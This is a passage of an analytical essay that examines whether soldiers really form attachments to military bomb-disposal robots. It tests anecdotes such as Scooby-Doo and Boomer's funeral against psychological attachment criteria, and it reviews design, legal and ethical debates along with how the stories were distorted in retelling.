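Imran Khan and Elisabeth Blagrove, of the University of Warwick, think robotics researchers use the words "attachment" and "bond" far too freely. Their paper, *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (2026), takes its standards from research on people and animals, mainly that of the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. She held that an affectional bond has five features: it lasts, nobody else can replace the partner, it matters emotionally, the person wants to stay near the partner, and involuntary separation causes distress. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the partner and can use the partner as a safe base for exploring.

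Khan and Blagrove define a second kind of relationship, the "affective social bond", by two tests of their own. The first, selectivity, is whether a person prefers this partner to a matched alternative. For a robot, the best alternative is an identical unit that shares no history with the person. The second, regulation, is whether this particular partner measurably changes the person's emotional or bodily state, for example by reducing the rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a difficult task. They insist on such measurements because a robot that remembers someone's name can easily appear to have a relationship with them.

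Their procedure consists of four questions about a person and a robot:

1. Is there a tie at all, judged by four of Ainsworth's five criteria (all but specificity)?
2. Is the tie selective?
3. What does the robot regulate?
4. Does the robot provide security?

For a relationship to count as an attachment, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 must be yes. For an affective social bond, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 must be yes. If the answer to question 1 is yes and the others haven't been tested, the relationship is only an "affectional tie". Khan and Blagrove ask researchers to record "not tested" separately from "not met", which is useful for a case like Scooby-Doo, where nobody tested any of the questions.

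| Criterion | What Bogosh's account offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A painted record of missions, but no dates | Unknown |
| Specificity | The technician refused a new robot | Met |
| Emotional significance | He was visibly upset | Met |
| Wish for proximity | He wanted the robot back, but he also needed one for work | Unknown |
| Distress at separation | He was upset after the robot's destruction | Met |
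| Security | No sign that he turned to the robot for comfort | Unknown |
| Selectivity | No choice between matched robots | Unknown |
| Regulation | No measurements | Unknown |

Even the three criteria marked as met depend on one mechanic's memory of one visit. The evidence for distress is the weakest. Khan and Blagrove warn that distress at losing a robot is easy to confuse with irritation at a broken tool, and Scooby-Doo's operator may also have been shaken by the explosion. The mission marks may not show persistence, because a busy team could cover the side of a robot with them in a few weeks, and Khan and Blagrove want evidence from after the novelty has worn off.

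The technician's refusal of a new robot meets Ainsworth's criterion of specificity but not the stricter test of selectivity, because he may have wanted a machine whose quirks he knew, as Brady did. Khan and Blagrove suggest separating such motives by giving one robot's history to another. The repair shop could have tried something similar by fitting Scooby-Doo's painted camera head to a new body. If the technician had been happy with that, he presumably cared more about the robot's identity and record than about how it handled.

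The case seems least likely to meet the security criterion. The robot kept its operator safe, but by driving away from him towards the bomb. A frightened child runs to a parent, and nothing in Bogosh's account suggests that the technician sought the robot's company when he was afraid. On the evidence we have, "attachment" in the strict sense is therefore the wrong word for this story. Even "affectional tie" is a generous description, because we don't know whether the case meets two of the four criteria in question 1.

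Khan and Blagrove give that status to EOD operators' relationships with their robots, citing Carpenter's 2016 book on the subject. They first write that this and similar evidence satisfies "some of Ainsworth's criteria", but a few sentences later they write of "all criteria being satisfied". Their table supports the weaker claim, because they treat selectivity as untested there. They equate selectivity with Ainsworth's criterion of specificity, so the EOD evidence can meet at most four of her five criteria.

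They also say that some operators decline an identical replacement and ask for their own robot to be repaired. The dissertation's findings contain no such refusal, so it is unclear how many cases there are besides Scooby-Doo. The claim that EOD personnel have "no incentive to anthropomorphise" their robots is also wrong, since Carpenter's interviewees mentioned loneliness, boredom, morale and a good laugh as incentives.

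Khan and Blagrove think researchers have established selectivity in only one case, that of people who owned AIBO, Sony's robot dog. After Sony withdrew support in 2014, owners paid another firm to keep their own units running when they could have had a working replacement. Scooby-Doo's operator made much the same request, but Garreau had only the repairer's account of it, while the AIBO researchers interviewed both the owners and the repair firm.

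A recent experiment gives another reason not to infer a bond from the way soldiers talk about a robot's death. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned and turned as if it were interested. The students then switched the arm off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once, as in an ordinary shutdown. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself first. All 40 described the movement in human or animal terms. Most of those who saw the ordinary shutdown reacted as if the robot had "died", while most of the other group said it "went to sleep". The second group also found the robot more likeable, intelligent and alive.

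The study was small, and the arm moved more expressively than a TALON because an animator had helped design its movements. Still, these students spoke of death after two minutes with a machine, far too short a time to form a bond by any of Ainsworth's criteria. Oberlender and Erel also cite research on Twitter posts about the end of the Mars rover Opportunity and other robots, which people often wrote about in the same kind of language they used for dead celebrities. Jed said that a robot had "given its life," but these findings suggest he might have said the same of a robot he hardly knew. The technician's refusal of a new robot is stronger evidence of a bond than anything he or the others said.

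### Whether it changed decisions

If soldiers care about a robot, they might take risks to protect it, which would defeat the purpose of having one. Singer told Live Science about an EOD soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that was out of action. Live Science presents this as an example of a soldier risking his life because of a bond with a robot. But the article does not name the soldier or quote him on why he ran, and he could have had good reasons unrelated to affection.

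The soldier's run under fire to retrieve a robot would make sense even without affection for it. A robot was expensive, and a team without one might have to send a person to the next bomb. Live Science itself reports that insurgents captured robots for their own use. Retrieving robots was also a normal part of the job. Jeremy, an Army team leader, told Carpenter that somebody had to go and get robots that lost their connection, got stuck or became tangled in the line for an explosive charge. The run under fire was an extreme version of this task, though affection may have made the soldier run faster or think less about the danger.

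Carpenter asked her interviewees directly about decisions that put a robot in danger, and she concludes that, by the operators' own account, the danger did not affect their decisions. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," said Rashad, an Army staff sergeant. When she asked Brady whether the danger to a robot had affected his decisions, he answered "yes and no." He had sent robots to pull on things that might explode, because losing one was much better than losing a person, but he was reluctant to lose a machine he had got used to. Carpenter says that she had less information on this point than on others and that it needs more research.

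Her question was mostly about sending a robot in, while Singer's story is about going out to retrieve one. Someone who would never endanger a colleague to spare a robot might still take a risk himself to recover it. Professional pride may also have influenced the answers, since few bomb technicians would want to tell a researcher they had hesitated because of a robot. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a news item about the dissertation, reports that soldiers said attachment did not affect their performance, but Carpenter still wondered whether it could.

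Laboratory studies show that feelings about a robot can affect behaviour when little is at stake. Oberlender and Erel cite experiments in which people hesitated longer to switch off a clever and agreeable robot, or left one on after it protested. Even in the laboratory, though, most people do as they are told, as Riddoch and Cross found with Pepper and the mallet. A TALON could not protest, and its operator had much stronger reasons to put it in danger than a student in a laboratory does.

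The clearest example of soldiers' feelings changing how they used a robot comes from González, who heard about a team that drove a robot they hated onto a bomb. Even that team's motive was partly practical, because the robot was unreliable and had often ended up in a ditch beside the bombs it was supposed to inspect. Wade's care for Fido was practical too. He kept its batteries charged and stowed it safely because, if anything happened to it, he would have to deal with the next bomb himself.

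## How the article was received and used

The article's first readers wrote mostly about the colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test. Three days after it appeared, New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007) retold the episode with some sympathy for him, though its writer supposed that seeing the same thing happen to people had clouded his judgement. Garreau doesn't say what the colonel had seen. On a bioethics blog, Hills, in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, called the article "incredibly touching and illuminating" and quoted the Scooby-Doo story at length. But the colonel's reaction made Hills wonder whether codes of ethics for robots overlooked that people bond with robots regardless of how sentient they are.

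The blog Kent's Imperative took the opposite view in *Emotion versus intellect in war*. Its writers had found the article through another blog, Belmont Club, whose author liked the anecdote, and they reacted with "amazement and disgust". They accepted that troops have always grown fond of equipment that kept them alive, but argued that American forces sacrifice equipment to save people, so wrecking a robot is fine if it saves a life. They thought the impulse to "make it stop" also leads people to favour retreat, and that the enemy tries to exploit it. They concluded that a country at war should not indulge such feelings, and that engineers should test new tools as destructively as necessary, and then go further.

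Kent's Imperative makes a good point about testing, since the only way to learn how far a robot can crawl on one leg is to let it crawl. But its writers give no reason to think that an officer who pities a machine on a test range is more willing to give up a war. They also overlook most of the article. Maxson's unit was fond of Sgt. Talon and still kept sending it out to bombs, which is what Kent's Imperative wanted.

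By November the same details had reached the military press. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentioned the robots' names, "promotions" and "Purple Hearts", keeping the quotation marks around the last two terms.

The article also interested people who build robots. FoAM, an arts and research group, took part in LIREC, a European research project on robots and virtual characters as long-term companions. On a project page, FoAM listed the article as a source of "interesting questions" and copied out five passages. They describe how quickly operators identified with a robot, Maxson's belief that nothing bad happened when Sgt. Talon was working, the quirks Bogosh noticed, and the lack of emotional cues in the design. Bogosh spoke of the quirks as character, which is awkward for designers because they normally try to remove such faults.

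### Whether to design for the bond

The fifth passage was Brooks's proposal for a robot that adapts to its team like a sheepdog. Brooks thought a team and a robot that had worked together for a long time would understand each other better. Ehrhard's idea of painting a face on the Global Hawk had no such practical use, because the drone flies too high for anyone to see the face.

Scheutz (2011), in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, gave reasons to be wary of such machines. His abstract mentions neither soldiers nor Garreau, and its examples are household robots such as the Roomba and the AIBO. Human emotions evolved among partners who also have them. Someone tempted to exploit a friend's affection may hold back out of guilt or empathy, but a robot feels neither. In Scheutz's example, a hacker takes over a personal robot and uses its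 owner's trust to sell things. In a war, the hacker would be an enemy, and a team's trust would be worth much more to him than a sale. The argument would apply to Brooks's sheepdog even if it knew its team, because a machine can recognise a soldier's walk without caring what happens to him.

As a remedy, Scheutz suggests requiring complex robots to process emotion, so that they could develop feelings about themselves and others. This would be a poor choice for bomb disposal. Technicians can in good conscience send a TALON to be blown up because it feels nothing, but if it had feelings about itself, the colonel's word "inhumane" would literally apply.

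Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also uses dogs as a model, but he has the person do most of the adapting. He writes about opaque military AI systems whose behaviour can surprise the people in charge of them. Dog handlers can't see into a dog's mind either, but they trust the dog because they have trained and worked with it, and they can sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants soldiers to get to know an AI system in the same way, by taking part in its training, trying to trick it into mistakes, and staying with it through repairs. The soldiers would then answer for what the system does, as handlers answer for their dogs.

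Wood thinks military robots should be expendable, so he does not want soldiers to feel the affection for them that people usually feel for dogs. He cites Scooby-Doo and the run under machine-gun fire as signs that soldiers may come to value a machine above somebody's safety. One of his solutions is to pair the soldier with a program that is loaded into a vehicle only before deployment. If a bomb destroys the vehicle, the program survives, along with everything the soldier has learned about it.

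That might have satisfied Scooby-Doo's operator if he mainly wanted a machine whose quirks he knew, but not if he was mourning the particular robot that had been blown up. Frankenstein, which was made from other robots' parts, is a more hopeful case for Wood. Even so, some of his other advice seems likely to produce the attachment he wants to avoid. He calls the systems "AI comrades" and hopes for a camaraderie that lasts beyond the battlefield. Wood admits that trust and detachment conflict, and he expects no final solution. The troops in Iraq grew fond of their robots without being told to treat them as comrades, so an army that does tell its soldiers to do this will have trouble preventing attachment.

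### Cruelty, rescue and the law

Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), first presented at a conference that year, considers whether limited protections modelled on animal abuse laws might one day cover robotic companions. She starts from the observation that people project life onto things that seem to act by themselves, even when nobody designed them to have this effect. She gives the colonel and the troops in Iraq as examples, quoting the Washington Post directly.

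Darling then argues that laws against cruelty to animals reflect our feelings more than the animals' capacities. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, though no biological difference justifies this. Campaigns to save the whales attracted few people until the public heard recordings of whale song. If people come to feel strongly enough about robots, they may want similar laws to protect them. Darling also borrows an argument from Kant, who thought that cruelty to animals makes people hard towards each other. A small child who can't easily tell a robot pet from a live one might learn cruelty by kicking the robot.

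The military robots support the first step of Darling's argument but fit badly with its conclusion. Her tentative definition of a social robot covers machines "specifically designed to socially interact with humans", which she notes may exclude military robots because they evoke attachment by accident. Widening the definition to include them would cause a worse problem, because a law against mistreating a mine-clearing robot would forbid the job it was built for, and someone would still have to clear the mines.

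Other objections came up when Darling spoke at Harvard's Berkman Center in 2013. According to Zuckerman's *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, she described a workshop where people bonded with toy dinosaurs called Pleos and refused to destroy one until she threatened to destroy them all. Andy Sellars, of the Digital Media Law Project, answered that stuffed animals could produce the same result. Darling cited Turkle's finding that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots, but this only partly answers the objection, because the people at the workshop were adults. Tim Davies, of the Berkman Center, said her argument concerned people's character, while the law generally deals with the consequences of their actions.

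Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, discusses Darling's argument and notes a problem the philosopher Joel Feinberg raised about moral harm in general. Someone who carries out a cruel act was presumably corrupt already, so it is hard to say how the act further harms his character. Calo also considers people who get hurt while saving a robot. American tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury, favors people who rescue other people. In a 1921 New York case, a man injured while trying to help a passenger who had fallen from a train could recover damages. In 1987, a New York court refused damages to someone who had rescued a cat from a roof. The law tends to treat risking yourself for a possession, even a living one, as a personal quirk. Calo asks whether it can continue to do so if people form "deep and predictable attachments" to machines.

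The cat case is a problem for Calo's argument. People also form deep, predictable attachments to pets, yet courts still refuse to compensate the rescuer. So either the cat's rescuer should also have won, or compensating a robot's rescuer needs a stronger justification than attachment. Calo suggests that robots may belong in a new legal category between person and object, partly because people attribute mental states to them, but people also attribute mental states to cats, with much better reason.

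His evidence is also weaker than he implies. He cites Singer and Carpenter for the claim that soldiers "sometimes jeopardize themselves" to preserve robots. But we don't know why the soldier Singer describes ran out under fire, and Carpenter's interviewees said that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. A court would need more evidence to decide whether such rescues are foreseeable.

### Sympathy for robots and for civilians

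In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl compare the colonel's pity for a machine with the way Western armies treat people. Remote warfare replaces large ground forces with drones, air strikes and local allies. It keeps soldiers far from the civilians it endangers, and Hoijtink and Tröstl argue that it also distances them morally. They ask how troops can care for robots but be indifferent to the local people in whose name they sometimes fight.

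They answer that affection for robots helps make war possible. It makes war more bearable by giving soldiers a sense of control and belonging, and some distance from the violence around them. They build on the work of Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar who studied the effects of the abstract language defence strategists used during the Cold War. They also hope the contrast can help critics of remote warfare, because people who feel uneasy about medals for robots may start to ask about the civilians.

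The contrast is uncomfortable, but it combines different groups of people. The bomb technicians Garreau describes worked on the ground in Iraq, and the bombs they disabled could have killed Iraqis as well as Americans. Greg Harbin, the drone pilot, steered his falling Predator clear of a school. Garreau doesn't report how the troops felt about Iraqi civilians, so his article can't show that fondness for robots goes with indifference to people, let alone that one encourages the other.

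Kent's Imperative, whose writers supported the war, had made a similar complaint in 2007. They wrote that they would save their emotion for the human casualties, including "true non-combatants". González worries instead that people will go on dehumanising one another even as they humanise the robots sent to kill them. This worry applies much better to armed robots than to bomb-disposal robots like Scooby-Doo.

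### How the stories changed

The Yuma story changed a good deal as people retold it. Garreau doesn't say how many legs the robot had, but Darling gives it six, the same number as a stick insect. In Zuckerman's notes on her talk, the colonel stops the test when the robot is down to two or three legs. The error may be Zuckerman's, because Darling's own article correctly quotes the passage about the "last leg". A blog post, *army general shows compassionfor robots* (2008), moves the test from Arizona to Los Alamos and calls the colonel a general in its title but a colonel in its text. Hoijtink and Tröstl add a crowd of soldiers and turn the colonel's complaint into a direct quotation. They also have him shrug, whereas Garreau's colonel "charged" that the test was inhumane. The Daily Beast's *Why Humans Love Robots Like People* identifies the robot as a TALON that had lost all but one leg, although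 TALONs run on treads.

Most of these changes are harmless, but one of Darling's affects her argument. Soldiers steered nearly all of the robots in Iraq by remote control, but she describes them as "autonomous" and says that their autonomous behaviour made them seem alive. Her general point may still hold, but her definition of a social robot requires some autonomy, so the troops' robots are even further from what her law would cover than she suggests.

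The science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons credits the Washington Post with reporting that troops had nominated several robots for medals. That sounds like an official procedure, but Maxson's unit gave Sgt. Talon its "purple hearts" informally.

The story of Scooby-Doo's operator became sadder as it was retold. Garreau described him as visibly upset, but a 2009 Live Science report on Singer's book said he had tears in his eyes and was inconsolable. Vice and Wood both quote the tears from Live Science. The story of the soldier who ran under fire also passed from Singer through Live Science to Wood. In the passage as Calo quotes it, Singer wrote that the soldier ran "fifty meters". Live Science converted this to 164 feet, which made a round number look like a precise measurement, and Wood repeats that figure.

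Singer may have taken the Scooby-Doo story from Garreau, but an online discussion of Singer's *Wired For War* includes details that Garreau didn't print. It describes Scooby-Doo as a PackBot that enemy fire destroyed in 2005, after 17 missions. These details make it more likely that the robot existed as Bogosh described it. They also suggest that the team didn't have it for long. At the pace Singer gives for bomb-disposal teams, 17 missions would take less than two weeks if the team used the robot every time. In *How humans bond with robot colleagues*, Gorvett (2018) mentions a box of robot remains that the manufacturers received with the note "can you fix it?" This could be a separate event or a version of Scooby-Doo's story that leaves out the technician.

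The story of Boomer's funeral comes from Reddit discussions on 18 September 2013, after Carpenter's study made the news, not from Garreau. According to Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013), one veteran mourned a robot called Boomer and blamed the Mahdi Army, an Iraqi militia, for its loss. Another veteran offered condolences and described the burial of a different robot, with a 21-gun salute. As Schroeder quotes the comment, the robot that received the funeral was an unnamed MARCbot, not Boomer.

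The same month, The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* presented such salutes as a general practice. In 2018, Gorvett combined the stories of the two robots and dated Boomer's funeral to 2013. González then added an open grave, a bugler playing "Taps" and a temperature of 114 degrees, none of which appears in the comments that Slate and Schroeder quote.

Even so, some troops may well have held a funeral for a robot. Singer mentioned one, and Harper's quotes a researcher, evidently Carpenter, as saying that some of her interviewees also reported holding one.

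The story of the robot that its team hated probably comes from Reddit too. González says a Marine "told me" the story, but the description of the robot's faults matches, almost word for word, a Reddit comment that Schroeder quoted in 2013. González may have interviewed the commenter or taken the words from the site, but in either case both accounts come from one anonymous witness.
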